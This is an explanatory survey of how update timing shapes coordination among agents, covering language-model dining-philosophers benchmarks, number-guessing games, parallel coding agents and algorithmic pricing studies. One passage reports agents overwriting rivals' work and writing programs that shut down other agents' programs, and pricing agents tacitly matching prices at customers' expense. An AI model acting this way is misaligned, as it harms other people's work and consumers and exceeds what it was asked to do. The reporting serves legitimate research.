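The agents in the previous section learn by adjusting their own policies as they go, but most language-model agents do not. A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a model such as GPT or Claude and carries out the model's reply. The developers finish training the model before the agent starts work, so the agent adapts only because each new description includes what has happened so far.

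Amato defines a policy as a rule that maps an agent's history to its next action. By this definition, these language-model agents never update their policies. But many of their decisions stay in force until the agent changes them, such as holding a resource, repeating a guess or keeping to a design. Such a decision resembles the single repeated action of the simplest learning models, in which every move is also an update. When several agents make such decisions at once, each responds to a situation that the others are about to change, as in simultaneous best response.

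The experiments can show whether agents interfere with one another when they act on the same outdated information, and what prevents this, but not whether models that retrain at the same time would converge. Most of them use copies of one model, which tend to make similar choices, on small artificial tasks.

### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) directly compared simultaneous and sequential action by having language models play the dining philosophers, a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If every philosopher picks up one fork and waits for the other, they are in a deadlock and nobody can eat.

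At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it holds, or wait. It can see whether its own two forks are free, but not the rest of the table. In one condition all five agents choose at once. In the other they choose one at a time and see the results of earlier choices. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes per condition, each of at most 30 steps, and ended an episode early if the agents deadlocked. For comparison, they also ran agents that chose at random:

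| Agents | Deadlock, at once | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per step, at once | Meals per step, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

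When the agents acted at the same time, every language model deadlocked more often than random play. For GPT-5.2, the difference could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its deadlock rate over 20 episodes is 11 to 47 per cent. The other four models were clearly worse than random.

Taking turns lowered the number of meals per step for all six kinds of agent. Most of that fall probably came from fewer actions per step rather than from any change in coordination. Random agents cannot coordinate, yet their rate fell to a sixth, which suggests that a step holds five actions when agents act at once and only one when they take turns. Four of the five language models ate more meals per action when taking turns. GPT-5.2, for example, ate 0.115, compared with 0.089 when acting at once. So acting at once is better if time is the main constraint, but usually not if the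 cost of running the model is. The rates for acting at once would also be lower if they included the time after a deadlock, when nobody would eat again.

### How agents that take turns still get stuck

Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60 per cent of episodes even when the agents took turns. Most of these episodes counted as deadlocked under the benchmark's rule that nobody had made progress for long enough, rather than as classic deadlocks. Claude agents waited in about 36 per cent of their actions, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini. In the stuck episodes, agents alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they could not get, and none of them put a fork down. Grok agents showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

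Newer models can also deadlock when they act in turn. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave five agents one turn each per round, in a shuffled order, for five rounds. Over 30 episodes per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 per cent of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 53 per cent. The prompts, available actions and episode length all differ from those in DPBench, so GPT-5.4 is not necessarily more prone to deadlock than GPT-5.2. The study did not test agents acting at the same time.

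Agents that take turns deadlock if all five pick up one fork each, in order around the table, even when a neighbour already has the other fork. Taking a first fork only when both are free prevents this, because the last agent would find its other fork gone and leave the remaining one on the table. The rule does not help agents that act at the same time, because at the start they all see two free forks.

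Deadlock is also an incomplete measure of coordination. In the June study, agents running Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller open model, deadlocked in only 17 per cent of episodes but never ate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained another small model, Qwen3-14B, on a reward that included a large bonus for avoiding deadlock, whether or not anybody ate. Its deadlock rate rose from 87 to 90 per cent after training, and it ate less. This was a single short training run, so it is weak evidence about training in general.

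### Why copies of one model choose alike

Five agents can hold one fork each only if they all hold the left fork or all hold the right. Agents that act at once therefore deadlock in the first step if they all reach for the same side. This happens 6 per cent of the time if each agent chooses left or right with equal probability. It happens 59 per cent of the time if each independently chooses the left with probability 0.9, and 95 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.99.

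The transcripts show how language models come to choose the same side. In one episode with three GPT-5.2 agents, all the forks were free and every agent took its right fork. One of them explained, "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first", and the other two gave almost the same reason.

Taking forks in a consistent order is a standard remedy, but the order must rank the forks themselves. If the forks are numbered and everyone takes the lower-numbered one first, the philosopher between the lowest and highest numbers reaches for the opposite side from everyone else, so the philosophers cannot all end up waiting for one another in a circle. Under "right fork first", everyone reaches for the same side, and they can. The agents had remembered the rule only in part, and because they were copies they all made the same mistake.

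Exact copies could not have done better by reasoning more. Identical agents that follow a deterministic rule, see the same things and act at the same time all take the same first action. They are then still in identical situations, so they take the same action at every later step too, and no agent can ever eat while its neighbour waits. Dana Angluin used this kind of argument in 1980 to prove that identical deterministic processors connected in a ring cannot choose a leader. In 1981, Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin proved that the dining philosophers problem also has no deterministic solution if all the philosophers follow the same rule and nothing distinguishes them.

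Turn-taking removes the problem because the second agent sees a table that the first has changed. The schedule itself gives the agents different roles.

Developers usually run language models at a temperature above zero, which means that the models draw their words partly at random. Copies of the same model will then word their reasons differently, but they may still choose the same action nearly every time.

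The effect of group size suggests that the agents in DPBench were nearly identical. With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90 to 10 per cent and Llama's from 77 to 17 per cent. Exact copies would deadlock at any size. But one agent that acts differently is enough to prevent a deadlock, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. If each agent reaches left with probability 0.9, all ten do so only 35 per cent of the time.

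This result, together with the remedies below, led Hasan and BusiReddyGari to change their conclusion. The first version of DPBench, from February 2026, reported that GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95 per cent of episodes with three philosophers, and presented simultaneous coordination as difficult for language models. The later version drops the three-agent condition because even random play deadlocks there about 60 per cent of the time. It attributes the failures to the rules of interaction rather than to a lack of ability.

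### What randomness, numbers and messages add

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. All the agents acted at once, and most conditions had 20 episodes:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| Prompt advises waiting a turn or two now and then | 0% | 0.275 |
| Prompt tells even-numbered agents to start on the right and odd-numbered ones on the left | 0% | 0.733 |
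| Prompt advises predicting what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Agents remember the last five steps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages before each action | 5% | 0.532 |

Advice to wait now and then gives agents the inertia that breaks two-agent cycles. It worked every time, but agents lost eating time while they waited.

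Numbers worked better, and the odd-and-even rule produced the most meals, although it shared them out least equally. The agents in the ordinary condition already had names, so they were not strictly identical, but they had no instructions for using the difference. A name or number helps only if all the agents also have a rule for assigning roles based on it. The designer has to write that rule beforehand, so the agents still depend on coordination done in advance.

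Messages helped only when the agents had time to answer one another. A single round of messages left Gemini's deadlock rate about the same, while GPT-5.2's rose from 25 to 65 per cent and Llama's from 77 to 93 per cent. In this condition, each message reached the neighbours a step late, after the sender had already acted. In the first version's tests, agents also did what they had announced only 29 to 44 per cent of the time.

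When Gemini agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each action, they could propose, object and settle on a plan, and they never deadlocked. Exact copies would gain nothing from these rounds, because they would send each other identical messages. The rounds probably work because the agents' first messages differ slightly by chance, and each further round lets them build on the difference. Three rounds require four to five times as many calls to the model.

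Memory made no detectable difference, which fits the argument about symmetry, because copies that remember the same events are still copies. The results for all of these remedies come from one model, though, and a rate of zero in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

### Guessing a number together

In the dining philosophers problem, agents that differ in almost any way escape the deadlock. The task in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) is more demanding, because the agents' differences have to produce the right total. Each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to one another or see one another's guesses, and they do not know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

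Suppose that ten identical agents must guess whole numbers that add up to a target of 63, and each repeatedly guesses the middle of its remaining range. If all guess 6, the sum of 60 is too low, and if all guess 7, the sum of 70 is too high, so they have no whole number left to try. Seven agents guessing 6 and three guessing 7 would reach the target, but identical agents cannot divide themselves into two groups. Riedl simulated such agents and found that they oscillate and generally succeed only when the target is divisible by the size of the group.

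Real language models did better than that. In groups of ten, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 solved between half and three quarters of the games, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved about one in ten. In 7,150 trial games with GPT-4.1, each extra group member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent, as expected if randomness helps copies of a model act differently.

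Riedl also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. This raised the success rate from 60 to 75 per cent for Gemini and from 51 to 71 per cent for Qwen3, but it made no significant difference for GPT-4.1. For most models, also telling the agents to think about what the others might do did not raise the success rate further. The similar advice in DPBench did work, but it also told the agents to wait if everyone was likely to reach for a fork.

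Qwen3 agents reasoned that "8 was too low but 9 was too high" and kept looking for a whole number in between without answering. Riedl fixed this by telling them in the prompt to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares four language models with human groups in the same game. Groups had 2 to 17 players and played up to 15 rounds per game. In half of the games, players also learned how far off they were.

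Small groups of models were faster than small groups of people under every prompt tested when the only feedback was "too high" or "too low". People were faster when they were also told the size of the error. With this feedback, groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 for the best model and 11.3 for the worst. Medium and large groups of Llama 3.3 with the simpler prompt used all 15 rounds in every game with this feedback.

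Maini and colleagues attribute the gap to overreaction. For every unit of error, human groups changed their total by 0.77 units on average and model groups by 1.39. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the error would still shrink each round with overreaction of that size. A group that starts 20 too high and always overreacts by 39 per cent would be about 8 too low after one round, 3 too high after two and 1 too low after three.

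The end of the game is harder. When the total is off by one, exactly one player has to change its guess by one while everyone else keeps theirs, but model agents rarely keep the same guess. No model agent did so for a whole game, whereas 19 per cent of human players in large groups did, which left fewer people who had to coordinate.

Maini and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its guess more often, and saved versions of it during training. The untrained model almost always changed its guess, and the last version almost never did. Groups of the intermediate versions often solved the most games, as the theory of random delay would predict.

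### Coding agents that work in parallel

Software work is closer to how people use these agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks, in which each agent adds a different feature to its own copy of the same codebase. The agents can message each other at any time, but nobody sets an order, so they are unsynchronised. Afterwards a program merges the two sets of changes and runs tests for both features.

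Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that wrote both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, groups of two, three and four agents succeeded 68.6, 46.5 and 30.0 per cent of the time. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds a feature that must also work. But if each feature worked independently with the same probability, the rates for three and four agents would fall only to about 57 and 47 per cent.

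Messages accounted for up to a fifth of the agents' steps and clearly reduced merge conflicts, in which two agents edit the same lines. Pairs whose first message contained a plan ran into conflicts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for other pairs. But messages did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents agreed on who would edit which lines but often not on what the code should do, so the merged program still failed its tests.

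Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures closely. In 42 per cent, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as though the partner were not doing it. A best-responding agent makes the same assumption in every simultaneous update.

However, the comparison does not isolate timing. An agent that works alone writes its second feature on top of its first, so it has up-to-date code and remembers why it wrote it that way. Measuring how much working at the same time hurts performance would require comparing these pairs with pairs in which the second agent starts from the first agent's finished work, and the benchmark does not include such pairs.

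In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers say that better prompts will not solve the problem and that agents need training in collaboration. Adding one paragraph to the prompt did solve the dining philosophers problem, but there the designer knew exactly where the agents would collide, which nobody knows in advance in a large program.

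A single agent is often a better choice than a team. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), lists the structures as a single agent and four kinds of team: independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. When that agent scored above a certain level, adding more agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule held for 94 per cent of the combinations on two further sets of programming and computer tasks. The full statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so the rule is a rough guide.

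### Large groups of newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents, all running on the company's own models, were asked to build a computer game together over 12 hours. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were merged because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

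Newer models got most of their changes accepted, and two of them, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, did so mainly by keeping to separate files. This makes it safe for agents to work at the same time, because one agent's changes seldom affect another's, but it also means they hardly work together. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had a high rate of accepted changes while its agents shared files.

The same study reports cases of copies making the same choice. In an early run, 30 agents came online at the same moment, and 18 of them created a separate working version of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system that could handle only a few at a time. With no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Computers that share a network channel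 avoid this by waiting a random time after each collision, and longer after each further one, but the agents did not adopt such a rule.

Acting alike is useful when agents need to match. Two copies that start from the same information would probably choose the same file format on their first attempt, without exchanging messages or taking turns. Acting alike can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. When Anthropic's agents set prices as competing sellers, they had no way to talk but matched one another's prices to the penny using only a public list.

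Some conflicts would remain whether agents acted simultaneously or in turn. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. No outcome could satisfy all three, so an agent that only pursued its own goal would overwrite the others' work whenever it could. Many agents did this, and some wrote programs that automatically shut down their rivals' programs. The conflict ended peacefully only when agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and agreed to stop or to let a test decide. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached such a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

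Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than these, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Variety alone may not be enough for agents to coordinate, though. In Maini and colleagues' guessing experiments, small groups of mixed models that knew the size of their error needed 13.8 rounds on average, more than small groups of any single model. The mixed agents behaved more differently from one another but did not use their differences to divide up the task.

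## Choosing an update schedule when modelling AI agents

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues recommend simultaneous updating as a model of agents without a scheduler because it needs no agreed order. The choice of schedule matters because, in their results, two players who update simultaneously usually cycle, while three or more usually settle. But uncoordinated agents would seldom update at the same time, and a modeller can estimate how often their updates would overlap.

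### Arguments for and against revising at once

Simultaneous updating spares the modeller an arbitrary choice. In the battle of the sexes, whoever writes the turn order decides whether X or Y gets the better evening, and nothing about two agents without a scheduler favours one order over the other. (Drawing the order at random is fairer, but it still assumes that the agents take turns.)

A simultaneous model can also suit agents that update at different times, provided they don't see each other's latest changes. Suppose two companies each retrain an agent on last month's data, and one finishes on Monday and the other on Thursday. If the second company has not seen the first one's new agent, each new agent responds to the other company's old one. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, doubts that competing pricing programs update at exactly the same time, but accepts that programs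 unaware of their rivals' current prices act as if they did.

Some environments do have common rounds. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) mentions repeated auctions and Western Australia, where the law has required petrol stations since 2001 to change their prices simultaneously, once a day.

Most agents do not update in shared rounds. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) argued that social systems seldom have a global clock, and that people act at unrelated times on information that may be imperfect and late. Agents also update at different speeds because their owners differ in technology, computing power and access to data.

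Real agents rarely compute exact best responses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that language-model agents sometimes pass up a profitable price cut because they expect the rival to cut its price in return. Conventional learning programs respond to their accumulated results, not to the rival's latest price. This is a problem for best-response models under any update schedule, so it is not a reason to prefer sequential updating.

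### When uncoordinated timing resembles taking turns

Suppose that n agents each revise at random moments, at an average rate r, and that a revision takes a time d from observing the others to acting. Another agent's revision overlaps with a given one if it starts less than d before it or less than d after it. The other n − 1 agents start 2(n − 1)rd revisions in that window on average. If their timing is independent, the chance that they start none is

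exp(−2(n − 1)rd).

For agents that revise once a day on average, the share of revisions that overlap with no other is:

| Agents | Revision takes 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |
| 10 | 99% | 88% | 47% |
| 100 | 87% | 25% | 0.03% |

If ten agents each revise once a day at a random time, and each revision takes ten minutes, they mostly take turns without coordination. Even when some revisions overlap, the agents are far from all updating at once. The chance that all ten start within the same hour is about four in a trillion.

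An overlap also does less harm than a simultaneous update. If two revisions of equal length overlap, the agent that starts first also acts first, so only the other agent acts on outdated information. The share of revisions based on current information is therefore exp(−(n − 1)rd), which for ten agents is 69 per cent if a revision takes an hour and 94 per cent if it takes ten minutes.

The formula should count only agents whose choices affect one another. If a thousand programs each exchange files with five others, n is 6.

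How much overlap between updates a modeller can ignore depends on the conclusion they want to draw. The two file-format programs leave their cycle as soon as one of them revises alone, so even frequent overlaps only delay them. Overlaps must be rarer to support claims about which equilibrium agents favour in the long run. Under log-linear learning, for example, joint revisions generally have to be rarer than mistakes.

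For agents that learn by trial and error, d includes the learning phase. An agent that starts gathering data for its next policy as soon as it adopts the current one is always revising, so its revisions overlap with those of the other agents. Revisions also overlap when coding agents spend an afternoon working on separate copies of one program. Turn-taking and lockstep are both poor models of such agents, because their revisions overlap but finish at different times. In the simulation by Yongacoglu and colleagues, learning phases of unequal length probably helped the agents to settle.

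### What makes agents revise together

The formula assumes that agents revise at independent times, but a shared trigger can make them revise together. A surge in demand or a market crash can prompt every agent to revise in the same minute. When a company releases a new version of a language model, the agents that switch to it all change their behaviour at about the same time. If a fifth of all revisions follow shared triggers, at most 80 per cent can be solo, however quickly the agents act.

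Daily routines also bunch revisions together. If ten agents each revise once during the same eight working hours, and a revision takes an hour, only about a tenth of revisions avoid overlap, compared with 47 per cent when the agents spread them over the whole day. Firms may also time their revisions to exploit such routines. Conjeaud and colleagues quote a pricing service that advises sellers to schedule their "most aggressive moves" during competitors' off-hours.

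Conjeaud and colleagues model shared triggers with a single number, q. Two firms revise at random moments, and whenever one revises, the other joins in with probability q. This is equivalent to giving each firm its own random clock and adding a third clock that makes both revise together. The share of a firm's revisions that coincide with the other's is 2q/(1 + q), which rises from zero at q = 0 to a third at q = 0.2, two thirds at q = 0.5 and one at q = 1.

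They also suggest that q could measure how quickly one firm's program detects and responds to a change on the other's website. That interpretation is less convincing. A program that updates because it has seen its rival's new price is responding to that price, which is closer to taking turns.

### Cooperation that depended on a common clock

The best-known case in which the schedule changed a prediction comes from biology. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a grid who each cooperated or defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. In every generation, all players simultaneously copied the highest scorer in their own neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in changing patterns, which suggested that living in a fixed place might explain how cooperation survives.

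Huberman and Glance repeated Nowak and May's simulation on a grid of 99 by 99 players, with one defector in the middle. When all players updated at once, they got the same symmetrical pattern, which was still changing after 217 generations. When they let at most one randomly chosen player update at a time, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.

In a 1994 reply, Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May argued that their main results also hold in continuous time, when players are scattered at random in two or three dimensions, and when the highest scorer does not always win. *More Spatial Games*, also from 1994, gives conditions under which cooperators and defectors coexist.

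The payoffs help explain how the two sides could disagree. In the simplest version of the game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b (more than 1) from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player meets its eight neighbours and itself. A lone defector scores 8b, the cooperators next to it score 8, and those one step further out score 9. If b is below 9/8, the defector's neighbours copy a cooperator who scores 9, so defection cannot spread under any schedule. If b is higher, the defector's neighbours start to copy it, and what follows can depend on whether they switch together or one by one. Huberman and Glance's result therefore cannot hold for all payoffs, but it shows that some published patterns depended on simultaneous updating.

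Acting on old information had a different effect from updating simultaneously. When Huberman and Glance's players updated one at a time but responded to out-of-date scores, cooperation survived, and longer delays led to more cooperation. A modeller who tests only the order of updates would miss the effect of delay.

Later work gives no general rule about which schedule favours cooperation. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, but would prefer the other to do the work. According to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, if each player cooperates with some probability, fixed neighbourhoods promote cooperation in this game only when players update asynchronously, and inhibit it when they update together. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a sum and both receive the lower one, but whoever named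 it gets a bonus at the other's expense. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* reports very similar results under both schedules.

Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied schedules between simultaneous and sequential updating and found evidence of a first-order phase transition, in which the outcome jumps instead of changing gradually. Results from purely simultaneous or purely sequential updating may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens under the schedules in between.

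### Pricing programs that update together, in turn or at random

Economists have studied the same question with programs that set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, had Q-learners set prices simultaneously in every period, knowing both firms' previous prices. The programs kept prices above the competitive level by punishing undercutting. If one undercut the other, both cut their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again.

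Klein's two programs take turns, and each responds only to its rival's current price. With few prices to choose from, they often settled on a fixed high price and punished undercutting. As the number of available prices grew, they more often ended up in Edgeworth cycles, in which firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. Average prices still stayed above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues put the profits in Klein's basic case about midway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

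*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) draws too neat a contrast between fixed prices under simultaneous play in Calvano and colleagues' study and cycles under sequential play in Klein's. Klein's programs also reached fixed prices when they had few to choose from. The studies also differ in their products, which are identical across firms in Klein's study but not in Calvano and colleagues', and in how much the programs have to learn. With 15 possible prices, a program that remembers both previous prices has 225 situations to learn about, while one that responds only to its rival's price has 15.

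There are reasonable objections to both simultaneous and sequential updating. Klein thinks competing programs are unlikely to update simultaneously. Calvano and colleagues reply that taking turns forces a firm to keep its price for two periods, although software can change prices very quickly, and that this commitment may itself make high prices easier to sustain.

Conjeaud and colleagues avoid both assumptions by varying q, and they also vary what the programs can see:

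| What each program sees | Always revise together (q = 1) | Revise independently (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own profit | High prices, if it seldom experiments | Competitive prices |
| Rival's average price since its own last update | High prices, with punishment for undercutting | Profits barely above random pricing, hardly any punishment |
| Rival's current price | High prices, with punishment | High prices, with punishment |

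The top row shows how timing alone can produce high prices. Suppose that each program can charge a high or a low price. When both charge the low price, each earns little and lowers its estimate for that price. If they update together, both estimates fall below those for the high price at about the same time, so both programs switch to the high price and are rewarded. If they update independently, the program that switches first loses customers to its rival, which is still charging the low price, and switches back. When Conjeaud and colleagues changed the schedule from q = 1 to q = 0 partway through a run, the programs stopped returning to high prices.

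Knowing the rival's current price removes most of this dependence on timing. The results for programs that see the rival's prices come from only ten runs per setting, but the difference between the average price and the current price is large.

Conjeaud and colleagues report that most economists who have studied Western Australia's rule requiring simultaneous petrol price changes think it raised prices and encouraged tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices public without this requirement, and competition increased. The two markets differ in more than timing, so the comparison supports the simulations only weakly.

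### How relative speed decides who leads

Revising at different rates can also make one agent the leader. In the battle of the sexes, suppose X revises once a month and Y revises every day. If both are at the ballet, a best-responding X stays there and earns 1, because it would be alone at the movie that evening. But if X judges each choice by its average payoff over a month, it learns to go to the movie, where it spends the first evening alone and then earns 2 on each of the other 29 once Y joins it, an average of 1.93. X can learn this without knowing anything about Y's payoffs.

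In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) analyse a platform that classifies people who adapt to its rules. If one side updates much more often than the other, the faster side has nearly finished adapting before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore experiences the consequences of its choice after the other has reacted, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game. They prove that, under certain conditions, the two sides converge to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

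Whether a spam filter or the spammers lead depends on how often each side updates. If the filter stays unchanged for months, spammers write emails to get past it, so the filter leads. If the company retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer's success depends on how the filter reacts, so the spammers lead. Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares and then return.

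The result requires one side to update much faster than the other, and leading is not always an advantage. When the platform uses logistic regression, a standard classification method, and people want a high score, Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do better if the people lead. A platform with enough computing power can make the people lead by updating more often than they do.

Firms can also choose strategically how often to update their prices. Klein describes a model by Brown and MacKay in which competing firms choose to update prices at different frequencies. One firm then leads, the other follows, and both earn more because prices rise.

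### Language-model agents that set prices

An agent that revises its strategy less often than its opponents can still adapt faster. Bichler and colleagues had one language-model agent choose a new pricing plan only every 25 periods, based on a summary of its results, while its opponents, conventional learning programs, updated after every period. Over 2,000 periods, the language-model agent made about 80 revisions and earned 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit, mainly by undercutting. The learning programs needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle when they played one another, so in practice they adapted more slowly.

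The same study shows how easily a modeller could attribute to timing an effect that has another cause. When two copies of the 25-period agent competed, prices fell towards the competitive level. When the agents instead set a price every period and saw the full history, including their rival's prices, prices stayed high. Bichler and colleagues then changed the features one at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices most. Updating in blocks of periods, together with choosing probabilities instead of a single price, lowered them further. They ran each variant only five times, and the runs varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

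Agents can also become leaders and followers even when they act at the same time. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four small language models from different companies in a market where all sellers set prices simultaneously for 200 periods. Markets in which every seller ran Claude captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from monopoly pricing, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

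When the models competed with one another, Gemini usually set the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents below it and earned more. No seller moved earlier or updated more slowly than the others, so Gemini became the price leader through its behaviour. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)* points out that studies of pricing agents usually assume identical or nearly identical agents. Such studies cannot detect these leader and follower roles.

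### A procedure for modellers

A modeller can check how much a conclusion depends on timing in six steps:

1. Write down the schedule. It should specify which agents can revise at each moment, what they see when they do, and how long they take to act on it.
2. Estimate n, r and d, and the share of revisions that follow shared triggers. Logs of past behaviour are the best source. For agents that do not exist yet, a range of values is more honest than a single guess.
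3. Run at least three schedules: one agent at a time in random order, everyone at once, and self-chosen times with a realistic delay. Most theorems apply to the first two, but the third is usually closer to agents without a scheduler.
4. Vary the delay from zero to the whole interval between revisions, and vary q, or its equivalent for more than two agents, from 0 to 1. Include several values in between, in case the outcome jumps.
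5. Give the agents different speeds, then swap which of them is slow. Keep the information they receive the same throughout.
6. Report which conclusions hold in every run. For the others, report the delays, correlations and speeds at which they fail.

The two file-format programs show what such a report could contain. Suppose that they start with different formats, that a revision takes no time, and that whenever one program revises, the other revises at the same moment with probability q. They match as soon as one revises alone, which takes 1/(1 − q) revisions on average, counting a joint revision as one. That is two revisions at q = 0.5 and ten at q = 0.9, and at q = 1 they never match. If one program revises nine times as often as the other, it switches to the other's format nine times out of ten. The modeller can therefore predict that the programs will agree on a format unless all their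 revisions coincide, and that they will usually agree on the format of the program that revises less often.
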